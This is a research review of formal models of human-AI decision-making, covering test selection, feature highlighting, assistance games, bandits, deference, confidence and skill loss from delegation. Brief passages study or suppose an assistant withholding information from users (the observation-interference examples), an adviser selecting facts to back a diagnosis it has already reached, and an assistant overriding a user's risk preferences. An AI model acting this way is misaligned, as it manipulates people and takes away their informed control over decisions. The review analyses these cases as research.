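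Suppose the adviser can show a doctor either a patient's temperature or a blood marker, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. The doctor knows that temperature has a true weight of 1. The marker has a true weight of 0, but the doctor believes that a high level counts against infection and gives it a weight of −1. If the doctor sees only a temperature two standard deviations above average, they use the correlation to guess that the marker is one standard deviation above average, subtract 1 for it, and predict 1 instead of 2.

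If the adviser always shows the temperature, every prediction is half as far from average as it should be, and the error is 0.25 for each patient. Always showing the marker is worse, with an error of 0.75 even after the doctor has learned to ignore it. But if the doctor masters a test after one viewing, the adviser can show the marker once, with an error of 1.75, and the temperature from then on, with no error. After seven patients, this policy has the same total error as always showing the temperature, and its advantage then grows by 0.25 with each patient. With δ = 0.99, the discounted total is 1.75 for this policy and 25 for always showing the temperature. The best policy therefore includes a worthless test, because seeing it once corrects the doctor's false belief.

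Guan and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that stationary policies can do arbitrarily badly. If any two tests are correlated, there are true weights, starting beliefs and a speed of learning for which the best stationary policy has many times the error of the best policy overall. The ratio of the two errors grows at least in proportion to δ/(1 − δ), so it increases without bound as δ approaches 1.

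The result depends on a questionable assumption about how people learn. The doctor in the example makes predictions that are half as strong as they should be and doesn't correct them after learning each patient's outcome, because in the model a test's weight can change only when the doctor sees that test. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that people might also learn from guessed results, and leave this for future work. A real doctor who saw only temperatures and outcomes would probably learn how well temperature predicts infection, including through what it indicates about the results of other tests. Always showing the temperature would then cause no lasting error in this example.

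### Varying the tests and then settling

We don't need such an extreme case for it to be worth varying the tests. Guan and colleagues work out exactly what to do with two equally informative tests, only one of which the adviser can show to each patient. The doctor starts by giving both a weight of zero, and each viewing of a test divides the error in its weight by α. If the correlation ρ between the tests is low, the adviser should pick one and stay with it. It should alternate between them if ρ is above

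ρ* = √[(1 − δ)/(1 − δ/α²)]

The threshold is about 0.36 when δ = 0.9 and each viewing halves the error (α = 2). It falls to about 0.12 if the adviser is more patient (δ = 0.99), and rises to about 0.62 if the learner is slower (α = 1.1) and δ stays at 0.9.

Alternating between the tests lowers the doctor's long-run error. Suppose both tests have a true weight of 1. A doctor who sees only test 1 learns to read it but keeps giving no weight to their guess about test 2, and their error settles at 1. A doctor who sees both in turn ends up with an error of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the tests. That is 0.87 at a correlation of 0.36 and 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9. The error is smaller at the higher correlation because a doctor who understands both tests can infer more about the one they don't see from the one they do.

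The adviser should keep alternating between these two tests forever, because neither is better in the end. Usually, though, one set of tests is best once the doctor has learned enough. Guan and colleagues prove that in that case the best policy settles on that set after some number of patients. They call this "explore-then-commit", a term from research on slot-machine problems, in which a gambler tries several machines before sticking with one. The gambler explores to find out which machine pays best, whereas the adviser already knows how informative the tests are and varies them so that the doctor will learn.

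Simulations suggest that never varying the tests usually increases error much less than in the worst case. With two tests, one shown per patient, and randomly drawn weights, the best policy's error was 93 percent of the best stationary policy's when the correlation between the tests was 0.5. At a correlation of 0.99 it was 53 percent, so sticking to one test nearly doubled the error, though tests that closely correlated are almost the same test. The period of variation can be long. In one simulated case with a slow learner, it lasted 49 patients at a correlation of 0.6 and more than 150 at 0.99. It was much shorter when the adviser could show two tests out of three, because the doctor then saw more of them with each patient.

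Correlation also makes the best policy much harder to find. The adviser can no longer value each test separately, because a test's value depends on which others the doctor has seen and how well the doctor understands them. Guan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of tests grows. An exact method for a limited number of patients must track how often the doctor has seen each test. With 10 tests and 600 patients, a table of these counts could have about 6 × 10²⁷ entries.

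Approximations can still work well. In simulations with two tests, planning for the first 120 patients and then repeating the last choice achieved at least 99 percent of the best possible performance and took about 4 percent of the time needed to plan for 600. For larger problems, the researchers kept only the most promising plans at each step, which let them handle 25 tests with 5 shown per patient.

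They also examined how wrong information about the doctor affects the adviser, using two medical tests with a correlation of 0.8. A 50 percent error in the adviser's estimate of how quickly the doctor learns reduced performance by only 1.5 percent, while an equally large error about how the doctor guesses missing results reduced it by 19 percent. An adviser for correlated tests may therefore need to know more about how doctors connect the tests than about how quickly they learn.

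The doctors in all of these simulations filled in missing results correctly, but real people often fail to allow for correlations. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this correlation neglect in people who combine an AI's information with their own. When the two overlap heavily, the harm from misusing the AI's information outweighs its benefit, and it is better for either the person or the AI to decide alone. A doctor who neglects correlations would also gain less from seeing varied tests, because the gain comes from using one test to infer another.

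### What people infer from the selection

In both models, the adviser chooses the tests before anyone knows the results, so its choice reveals nothing about the patient. But if software reads a patient's whole file and picks out a few details, such as a slightly raised temperature, a doctor might reasonably conclude that the file contains nothing more alarming.

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study software of this kind, which has access to all the features of a case and highlights at most k of them. They compare two kinds of reader. A naive reader uses the highlighted facts and guesses the rest as if the software had picked those facts for no particular reason. A sophisticated reader knows the rule the software uses to pick them and also draws conclusions from the choice.

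A policy designed for one kind of reader can fail badly with the other. In one of the paper's examples, a case has two features. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or an odd number such as 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The software can show only one feature. It shows the first if their sum is odd and the second if it is even. A sophisticated reader who sees that the first feature is 0 knows the sum is odd, so the second must be 9. They can work out the hidden feature this way in every case, so they never make an error.

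A naive reader who sees the same 0 learns nothing about the second feature and guesses its average, 4.5. Their mean squared error is 10.25 under this policy, but would be 0.25 if the software always showed the second feature. Replacing 9 with a larger odd number makes the gap as large as we like. In another example, a policy that is best for naive readers leaves sophisticated readers with a large, entirely avoidable error.

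Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, partly because the best policies for sophisticated readers tend to be strange codes like this one. Finding the best policy for sophisticated readers is also NP-hard, even when every feature is a yes or no and the software can show only one. For naive readers, a computer can try every selection for each case, as long as k is small.

When the features are independent, the best policy for a naive reader is to highlight the most surprising one. Suppose 5 percent of patients have one symptom and half have another. A display that always shows the same symptom should show the common one, because readers are less certain about it beforehand. But software that chooses case by case should highlight the rare symptom when a patient has it, because the reader would otherwise assume it was almost certainly absent.

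When features are correlated, showing more of them can make a naive reader's estimate worse. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have condition A, condition B or neither. If the patient has neither, telling the reader that A is absent raises their estimate for B from 1/3 to 1/2. Their total squared error over both conditions rises from 2/9 to 1/4.

Guo and Spiess also tested highlighting on data from 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, with simulated readers who estimated each home's price and other characteristics. They set the error with nothing shown at 1. Showing the same ten features for every home reduced it to 0.39, and choosing ten for each home reduced it to 0.16. Showing all 43 features other than price reduced it to 0.24, so the readers did better with ten features chosen for each home than with all 43.

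This last result would be hard to repeat in a hospital. The software couldn't show a home's actual price, but it had that price when it chose what to highlight, so it could pick the facts that would lead a naive reader closest to the right answer. A diagnostic adviser doesn't have the right answer in advance. One that settled on a diagnosis and then chose facts to support it would raise the concerns about manipulation discussed earlier.

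The housing data also show that being sophisticated is hard in practice. With one feature highlighted per home, simulated sophisticated readers had an error of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for naive ones. On artificial data that matched their assumptions, sophisticated readers did better, with an error of 0.34 compared with 0.42 for naive readers. Guo and Spiess attribute the reversal to readers' inaccurate picture of how real homes vary. Drawing conclusions from what the software left out helps only if the reader's assumptions about the cases are accurate enough.

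### The assumption that seeing is learning

In all three models, the adviser and the person share a goal, the adviser can predict how the person will interpret what it shows, and the person takes in everything they see. None of the advisers gives an answer, so the person always has to reach a conclusion from the evidence.

The most important assumption in the first two models is that seeing a test always teaches the doctor how to read it, whether the doctor thinks hard about the result or barely glances at it. Guo and Spiess don't need this assumption, because their readers know from the start how the features are related and learn nothing from one case to the next. The doctors in the first two models also never forget what they have learned, though other models allow skill to decay.

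Learning of this kind requires feedback. A doctor can correct the weight they give to a blood test only if they find out which patients had an infection, but many patients recover at home without anyone confirming the diagnosis. Even with feedback, a few unusual patients in a row could make a doctor's beliefs less accurate for a while, which can't happen in the models.

Under this assumption, the adviser can hinder learning only by not showing a test. The models can't account for a doctor who sees every relevant test but learns nothing because the software also supplied the diagnosis.

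Case-by-case highlighting could also mislead people who are still learning. If software highlights a rare symptom only when a patient has it, a trainee who relies on the highlights will never see a patient marked as free of it. The trainee might then overestimate how common the symptom is. None of the three models covers this, since the only one with case-by-case selection doesn't include learning.

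Some evidence also suggests that people don't make full use of what they are shown. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies a rule much like the one-patient rule of Noti and colleagues, which reveals information when it expects a large enough improvement in the person's decision. In two studies with real users, people sometimes decided better when this rule chose what to reveal than when they chose for themselves, but the advantage varied between tasks. The researchers' analysis suggests this may be because people follow advice less when it arrives automatically than when they ask for it.

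## Learning what one wants and learning when to trust the adviser

The doctors in the last section's models were learning to read tests. They already knew they wanted an accurate prediction, and they never had to decide whether to believe the adviser, because it gave no answers. In practice, people often also have to learn what they want and when to trust an adviser. Someone arranging a home office finds out what suits them by trying it, and someone using diagnostic software finds out which of its answers to believe. Both kinds of learning can improve a person's results without making them better at the task.

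### When only the person knows the goal

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI working towards a goal that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a version that much later work builds on. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. The person knows θ, while the AI starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and the best pair of strategies is the one that earns the highest total discounted reward.

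In one of their examples, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the AI watches. The AI then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The AI starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Making two staples is worth 1.02, but the AI then infers a strong preference and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. Making one of each is worth only 1, but the AI then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the person should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the AI would do so only when θ was exactly 0.5.

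The person in this game teaches the AI because teaching raises the reward they share, although the rules don't reward teaching itself. Likewise, an AI that knows something the person doesn't has a reason to teach it only when doing so raises the shared reward.

Suppose an assistant can earn 10 points a week doing a job, while the person alone would earn 2. Teaching the person takes one week, in which the two of them earn only 4 points together, but afterwards the person can earn 9 alone. If the assistant is always available, teaching loses 6 points and gains nothing, because the assistant will still do the job better. If the assistant will be away for one later week, teaching gains 7 points that week, for a net gain of 1. An assistant that completely shares a person's goals may therefore never teach them unless the person will sometimes work alone or values being able to do the job themselves.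 In the coaching games described later, the AI's reward differs from the learner's.

Sharing a reward with people doesn't guarantee that an AI will show them everything, either. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) describe someone choosing between two settings for a computer command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better setting.

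The person sometimes makes mistakes, more often when the options are close in value. In the model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to its expected value. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, so the person picks it 98 percent of the time and earns 3.93. With the manual, they pick the better setting 99.9 percent of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1, and earn 3.86 on average. The assistant should therefore show the summary. The game ends after one command, so the person has no chance to use anything they might have learned from the manual.

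Emmons and colleagues also describe an assistant that can help someone install software only by removing versions from a list. It should remove the ones that won't work on the person's computer. The person then picks a working version but doesn't learn what was wrong with the others. The researchers prove that an assistant would never need to hide anything this way if it could tell the person everything without taking any time or effort. But explanations take time to read, and people may misunderstand them.

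These examples are tiny, but assistance games can now be much larger. Early ones had about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Recent work, such as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), still tends to assume that people know what they want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from round to round, but only in an order fixed before the game begins, so nothing that happens during the game can affect them.

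### When the person is still finding out

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. Its model is a slot-machine problem with several arms, each with an average reward that neither the person nor the assistant knows at first. In each round, the person suggests an arm based on the rewards they have had so far, and the assistant pulls either that arm or another one. The person sees which arm was pulled and receives the reward. The assistant never sees the reward, so it has to work out what the person likes from their suggestions alone.

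The researchers measure success by regret, which is the average reward lost by not always pulling the best arm:

R(T) = (μ* − μ₁) + (μ* − μ₂) + … + (μ* − μ_T)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the average rewards of the arms pulled in rounds 1, 2 and so on. A pair eventually succeeds if its regret per round falls to zero.

Chan and colleagues prove that this is possible if the person suggests the best-performing arm to date more often than any other. The assistant should mostly pull the arm that the person has suggested most often, but keep trying every arm, less and less frequently, to make up for people who settle too early. Suppose someone's usual desk layout gives them a good day half the time, and a new one would do so 80 percent of the time. Their first day with the new layout still has a 20 percent chance of being bad, and they may then never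 suggest it again. If the assistant assumed they knew what they liked, it would keep the old layout forever. Occasionally trying the new one would give them the chance to change their mind.

The assistant also needs suggestions that reveal enough about the rewards. As a result, someone who does well alone can be harder to help than someone who does badly. Suppose Maria and Tom each have two desk layouts, one that gives them a good day 80 percent of the time and one that does so 40 percent of the time. Maria tries each layout for three days, picks the one with more good days, tosses a coin if they tie, and never reconsiders. Tom keeps the same layout after a good day and switches after a bad one, a rule known as win-stay-lose-shift.

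Working alone, Maria picks the better layout 84 percent of the time, so she can expect good days 74 percent of the time after her trial. Tom leaves the better layout whenever he has a bad day, so in the long run he uses it three-quarters of the time and has good days 70 percent of the time.

Each of them now gets an assistant that knows the two percentages but not which layout has which. If the assistant leaves Maria's trial alone, it learns only which layout she chose. She repeats that suggestion every day, so the assistant can do no better than follow her. With Tom, the assistant can infer whether each day was good or bad, because he asks for a change only after a bad one. From a full record of his days, it can identify the better layout with near certainty and override him when he asks to switch.

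| | Good days alone | Good days with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | 74% | 74% |
| Tom | 70% | close to 80% |

Chan and colleagues prove the general version of this result. When rewards are either 0 or 1, an assistant paired with someone who follows Tom's rule can do as well as the best possible strategy for a player who sees every reward. But Tom learns nothing lasting, since he reacts only to the previous day. His performance rises by ten points with the assistant and returns to 70 percent without it, so the skilling effect is zero.

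The researchers also calculate how much the person's suggestions must reveal about which arm is best. If there are N arms and the assistant pulls a wrong one with probability at most f, the mutual information between the best arm and the suggestions must be at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits. With four arms and an error rate of 10 percent, the minimum is 0.8 bits. Even suggestions that meet this minimum may not be informative enough for the assistant to achieve that error rate.

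In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, people who followed Tom's rule had a regret of 3.5 with help, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. Across twelve simulated strategies, those whose early suggestions revealed more about the best arm generally had lower regret with help. The assistants also needed a reasonable idea of how the person learned. With the right model, they improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner, but assistants built for people who already knew what they wanted left three of the four worse off than with no help. These people were all simple computer programs, and Chan and colleagues don't claim that real people learn in the same way.

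Tom's success also depends on the assistant having the final say. Chan and colleagues tested a version in which the two players take turns, and another in which the assistant goes first and either pulls an arm or lets the person pull one. Tom's rule is less attractive in both, because every choice the assistant sees also takes effect, so he can't use his choices purely as signals. In the second version, the trained assistants first tried all the arms, which let the person find out what each was like. They then watched the person choose, and then pulled the arm they had identified as best. Trying all the arms resembles teaching, but the assistants do it only to find the best arm sooner.

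An adviser that leaves the decision to people still learns nothing from those who always follow its advice. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) studies a recommender that learns from the choices of well-informed users. Once its recommendations are moderately good, users follow them blindly, and the number of users needed to improve them further grows exponentially. Learning is much faster if the recommender indicates when two options look about equally good, because users then choose for themselves. Users who are still exploring are harder to learn from, and *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) proves that a recommender that sees only whether they accept its suggestions is at an unavoidable disadvantage.

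Helping someone find out what they want can also mean deciding which of their choices to treat as mistakes. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulate people who give losses more weight than gains and misjudge probabilities. Their assistant sees which type of reward the person received, estimates how much they value it, and removes the estimated bias before choosing. When the riskier option was better, the average return was 84.1 with help and 82.0 without, a difference that was not statistically significant, while an unbiased player earned 100.4. When the safer option was better, the return was slightly lower with help (159.2) than without (161.4). If someone would still dislike risk after reflection, an assistant that corrects for their caution is no longer helping them get what they want.

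### Teaching people when to defer

A person who knows what they want still has to learn when to trust the adviser. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach this before people started using an AI. They divided the person's decision into two parts, a rule for when to let the AI answer and an ability to answer alone. The teaching was meant to change only the rule. They assumed that the person's ability stays fixed, and justified this by saying that they were interested in experts.

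In the model, people judge a new case by the similar examples they remember, and fall back on their existing habits if they remember none. An algorithm picks teaching examples one at a time, choosing whichever would most reduce the combined errors of the person and the AI. The person answers each example, sees the correct answer and the AI's answer, and learns which of them should have handled it. The person then looks at two contrasting examples and writes down a rule, such as "the AI is good at questions about musicians".

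Mozannar and colleagues tested this on crowdworkers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. After nine teaching examples, 25 of the 50 people taught this way had written down the right lessons. Those 25 scored 62.8 out of 100 on the test questions, compared with 53.5 for the other 25, but the first group may have done better because they were more careful workers.

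The taught group scored 58.2 overall, about the same as the 57.6 of an untaught group who could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The taught group did better on questions they answered themselves (67.6 compared with 57.6) but worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 compared with 57.8). They had become better at recognising when to answer alone, but not when to defer.

A follow-up by Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used a language model to write the rules. Teaching people these rules improved their accuracy by 5.2 percent when they looked for traffic lights in noisy images with an AI's help. The teaching had no effect on multiple-choice questions, and showing the recommendations without teaching made people's answers to those questions worse.

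### Learning to use the AI's confidence

Many AI systems report how confident they are, so people can also learn from experience what level of confidence to trust. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) work out how hard this is. In their model, a doctor decides whether to give a patient a treatment that either will or won't help. Before deciding, the doctor has their own confidence that it will help and sees the AI's. Afterwards, the doctor finds out whether the treatment would have helped, even if they didn't give it.

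Suppose there are H levels of human confidence and B levels of AI confidence. In general, the doctor has to learn separately what to do for each of the H × B combinations. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, however the doctor learns, there are situations in which their regret over T patients grows at least in proportion to

√(H × B × T)

The regret per patient can still fall towards zero, but more slowly when there are more combinations to learn.

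The problem is easier if the two kinds of confidence are aligned. Perfect alignment means that when neither the doctor's confidence nor the AI's is lower, the chance of benefit is never lower either. For each level of their own confidence, the doctor then needs to learn only one cut-off, and should treat whenever the AI's confidence is above it. With 4 human levels and 10 AI levels, the doctor has to learn 4 cut-offs instead of 40 separate decisions. A simple learning rule then keeps regret to at most a constant multiple of

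√(H × T × log T)

This second bound doesn't depend on B. If the AI reports 100 levels of confidence instead of 10, the first bound becomes about 3.2 times as large and the second doesn't change. When H is small enough compared with log T, the researchers can remove H from the bound as well.

Alignment is different from calibration, which means that when an AI reports 60 percent confidence, the outcome happens 60 percent of the time. Suppose the chances that a treatment will help are as follows, and the doctor is doubtful about half the patients at each level of AI confidence:

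| | AI confidence 40% | AI confidence 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubtful | 10% | 70% |
| Doctor confident | 70% | 50% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because the columns average 40 and 60 percent. But if treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of benefit is above 60 percent, a confident doctor should treat when the AI's confidence is 40 percent and not when it is 60 percent. A doctor who sensibly puts more trust in higher AI confidence will make the wrong decisions for these patients.

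Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested their learning rule on records from two studies, one of a card game and one in which people judged paintings, sarcasm, cities and incomes. Alignment was imperfect in these data, but rules that learned cut-offs still had lower regret than one that learned every combination separately, except on the income task. The algorithms ran on people's recorded confidence, so the results show that alignment makes the problem easier, but they don't show that people would solve it this way. The proofs also hold only if the doctor learns the outcome whatever they decide, which isn't true of decisions like lending, where a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the customer would have repaid it.

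Other experiments tested whether people do learn from an AI's confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only the AI's reported confidence and predicted whether its answer was correct. They improved with practice even when the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and even when higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong.

People may learn much less without feedback. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), reliance on language models was usually high from the first trial, reaching 83 percent in one experiment, and reducing it required feedback about the right answers. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) adds that feedback can change people's stated beliefs about an AI's reliability without changing how much they rely on it.

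### Better trust without better skill

The participants in *Learning to Trust* got better at judging the AI without doing the AI's task themselves. Someone who does the task every day with an AI's help could also get better at judging the AI and mistake this for getting better at the task.

Suppose a trainee checking scans for fractures is right 65 percent of the time alone. The AI is highly confident about 70 percent of the scans and is right on 95 percent of those. On the rest it is right only half the time. At first the trainee always follows the AI and gets 81.5 percent of scans right. After some months, they learn to follow it only when it is highly confident and to use their own judgment otherwise, which raises their accuracy to 86 percent. Their trust is now well calibrated, but if the AI goes offline they will still be right only 65 percent of the time.

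A second trainee follows the AI on every scan but studies in the evenings, and reaches 80 percent alone. Their score with the AI stays at 81.5 percent. A hospital that looked only at results with the AI would conclude that only the first trainee had improved, even though only the second has become better at reading scans.

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, argue for measuring such changes separately, because people's competence, their reliance on AI and their ability to judge their own performance need not change together. They cite an experiment by Fernandes and others in which a language model improved people's logical reasoning, but they remained poor at judging how well they had done. Judging one's own performance matters for trust too, because the first trainee can use the AI well only if they know roughly how accurate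 they are without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, reports that studies often don't relate their measures to people's skill.

The right amount of trust also changes as the person learns. Suppose the AI is right 75 percent of the time on a new type of scan. Only the first trainee should follow it on these scans, but doing so may give that trainee little practice at reading them.

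## How reliance on AI and loss of skill feed each other

A trainee who leaves the hard scans to an AI gets little practice at reading them, and so has more reason to leave the next ones to it. The learner models described so far can't represent this loop, because their learners never forget what they have learned. In several models from 2026, skill can decline and people can change how much they rely on AI.

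### Practice, forgetting and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who faces many similar tasks and delegates a share p of them to an AI. The learner's skill is θ, a number between 0 and 1. The average error on a task is (1 − θ)² when the learner does it and (1 − θₐ)² when the AI does it, where θₐ is the AI's skill. Skill and delegation change over time as follows:

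rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the equation for skill, the term (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning from practice. The learner practises only on the tasks they keep, and learns more from each one when their skill is lower. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks delegated, p, and with the learner's current skill, θ. Δ sets how strong forgetting is compared with learning.

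In the equation for delegation, the learner delegates more when the AI's error is smaller than their own and less when it is larger. The parameter κ sets how quickly they adjust. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1 and slow their changes near either end. Huang and Vishnoi chose these factors for mathematical convenience and don't claim that people learn in exactly this way.

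If the learner always delegates the same share, practice and forgetting balance at a single level of skill:

θ = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

With p = 0.3 and Δ = 2, this is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. The learner's skill ends up at this level whether they start as a near-beginner or an expert. Delegating a little more lowers the final skill a little.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that when delegation instead responds to performance, there are two stable end states. The learner either masters the task and delegates nothing, or delegates everything and loses all their skill. A balance point lies between these states, where the learner is exactly as good as the AI and practice exactly offsets forgetting. With an AI skill of 0.5 and Δ = 2, the balance point is at θ = 0.5 and p = 1/3.

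Mathematicians call such a point a saddle, because it resembles the middle of a mountain pass. A learner could in principle reach it along one line, but a small push to either side of that line sends them towards one of the end states. The line therefore separates learners who will master the task from those who will come to depend on the AI.

### Two trainees who start out alike

Suppose Lena and Omar both start with a skill of 0.4 and use an AI with a skill of 0.5. Lena delegates 20 percent of her tasks and Omar delegates 28 percent. With Δ = 2 and κ = 3, the values that Huang and Vishnoi use in their illustrations, the equations give these paths:

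| Time | Lena's skill | Lena delegates | Omar's skill | Omar delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.40 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.44 | 38% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 19% | 0.39 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 3% | 0.14 | 99% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0% | 0.04 | 100% |

The units of time are arbitrary. Both trainees delegate more at first, because the AI is better than they are. Lena still practises enough to overtake the AI at about time 2, and from then on she delegates less and learns faster. Omar's skill also rises at first, but it peaks below 0.5. By then he delegates so much that he forgets faster than he learns, which makes the AI look better by comparison.

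At a skill of 0.4 the boundary lies at about 24 percent delegation, so Lena and Omar start on opposite sides of it. If each had kept delegating the same share, their skills would have ended at 0.67 and 0.56. The feedback between skill and delegation turns this modest difference into an extreme one. Economists and physicists call systems like this "path dependent" because small differences at the start can decide the final outcome.

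Huang and Vishnoi also prove that the boundary never falls as skill rises. Beginners can therefore delegate the least without losing their skill, but even a highly skilled person will lose theirs if they start out delegating enough.

### Why a better AI can cost more skill

Learners start delegating less only once they are better than the AI, so a more capable AI keeps them delegating for longer. Raising the AI's skill from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the balance point to a skill of 0.8 and a delegated share of 11 percent. Because the boundary never falls as skill rises, it is at most 11 percent for someone with a skill of 0.4. Lena delegates 20 percent, so she would now lose her skill as Omar did.

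Overestimating the AI has the same effect on skill. In a variant of the model, learners decide how much to delegate based on how skilled they believe the AI is. If Lena believed that an AI with a skill of 0.5 had a skill of 0.8, she would also end up delegating everything, but she would get the results of an AI with a skill of 0.5.

Early improvement in a person's results with AI can hide a loss of skill. At the start, Omar's average error is 0.33 with the AI and would be 0.36 without it. By time 10, his error with the AI has fallen to 0.25, but his error on tasks he did alone would be 0.74. A trainee who started with the same skill and never used AI would have an error of about 0.01 by then.

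Even Lena learns more slowly than she would have without the AI. Her skill at time 10 is 0.76, while the trainee without AI reaches 0.89, so the skilling effect is negative for her too. The effect can't be positive in this model, because trainees learn nothing from the tasks they delegate.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that any advantage in assisted performance must disappear no later than when the learner would have caught up with the AI by working alone. For a learner who starts with a skill of 0.4, catching up takes 0.7 units of time if the AI's skill is 0.5, 5.1 units if it is 0.8, and 10.9 units if it is 0.9. A hospital that evaluates a very good AI after a few units of time could therefore find that the AI helps trainees, even if they would eventually have done better without it.

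### The augmentation trap

Omar looks only at current performance. We might expect someone who foresaw the loss of skill to avoid it, but Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, show that they may rationally accept it. In their model, a decision-maker chooses how intensively a worker uses AI, from u = 0 (not at all) to u = 1 (full automation). The worker's output is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

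where S is the worker's skill. The first part is the worker's own contribution, which shrinks as the AI takes over. The AI raises output through two channels. The amount α doesn't depend on who is using the AI, as when it drafts a report from a template. The amount βS grows with the user's skill, as when an experienced consultant knows what to ask about a client's strategy. The term γu reflects the fact that people hand over the easiest tasks first, so each further step towards automation adds less.

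Skill changes at the rate

k(1 − u)(M − S) − kuS

where M is the most skill the worker could have and k sets the speed of both learning and forgetting. If usage stays constant, skill settles at M(1 − u), so someone who uses AI half the time ends up with half their potential.

The decision-maker maximises total discounted output. Caosun and Aral use a yearly discount rate r, which is higher for less patient people, instead of a discount factor. A rate of 0.10 corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.90 per year, and a rate of 0.33 to about 0.72.

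The simplest case is β = 1, where the AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. As long as full automation isn't worthwhile, the result depends on α:

- If α is at most kM/(r + k), the decision-maker doesn't adopt AI.
- If α is between that and (2r + k)M/(r + k), the decision-maker adopts AI, although output eventually falls below its original level.
- If α is higher still, output is higher in both the short and the long run.

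With k = 0.3, r = 0.1 and M = 1, the two thresholds are 0.75 and 1.25. Suppose α and γ are both 1, and the worker starts with full skill and an output of 1. The best choice is to use AI at an intensity of 0.125. Output jumps to 1.11, then declines as skill erodes, drops below 1 after about seven years and settles at 0.98. Discounted output over all future years totals 10.16 with AI and 10 without it. Because the early gains outweigh the later losses, a worker who cares only about output would make this choice even knowing about the later decline.

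Now suppose a manager who expects to stay about three years, and so has a discount rate of 0.33, sets the intensity of AI use. The manager chooses 0.26. Output jumps to 1.19, falls below 1 after about four and a half years, when the manager has probably left, and settles at 0.93. At the worker's discount rate of 0.1, this path is worth 9.97, less than the 10 they would have had without AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. In this model, workers who choose their own usage can't fall into the trap, because they could choose zero, but this assumes they stick to their plan when help is tempting.

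In this simple case, the worker is trapped exactly when the manager sets usage at more than twice the level the worker would choose. Caosun and Aral state that, wherever AI lowers long-run output, a sufficiently impatient manager will create the trap. This holds only if the worker is also fairly patient. If the worker's discount rate is 0.3 and α is 1.2, the worker would choose a usage intensity of 0.35. Even a manager who cared only about today's output would choose 0.6, less than twice that, so the worker would still be better off.

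The trap can also arise when the manager and worker are equally patient, if skill has value to the worker outside the job, such as in finding a new one. The employer has no reason to count this value when it sets AI usage. In the example with α = 1 and a discount rate of 0.1 for both, the worker is worse off if the outside value of each unit of skill is more than about 17 percent of what it produces at work.

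### When workers drift apart

The second channel, β, determines who uses AI the most. When β is above 1, skilled workers gain more from AI and use it more. If they lose skill, they use AI less and regain the skill, so workers with the same potential end up with the same skill. When β is below 1, the least skilled workers use AI the most. Losing skill then makes them use it even more, as it did for Omar.

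If this effect is strong enough, workers split permanently into two groups. Caosun and Aral give an example with a potential skill of 5, β = 0.3, α = 2.5 and γ = 1. A decision-maker who looked only at today's output would set AI usage at 1.25 − 0.35S, capped between 0 and 1, where S is the worker's current skill. A worker with a skill of 1.67 would use AI about two-thirds of the time and stay at that skill level. Workers who started below it would eventually fall to zero, and those who started above it would reach 5. Those who fell to zero would rely on AI entirely and produce only 1.5 each. A more patient decision-maker would use less AI, which would lower the threshold, so fewer workers would lose their skill.

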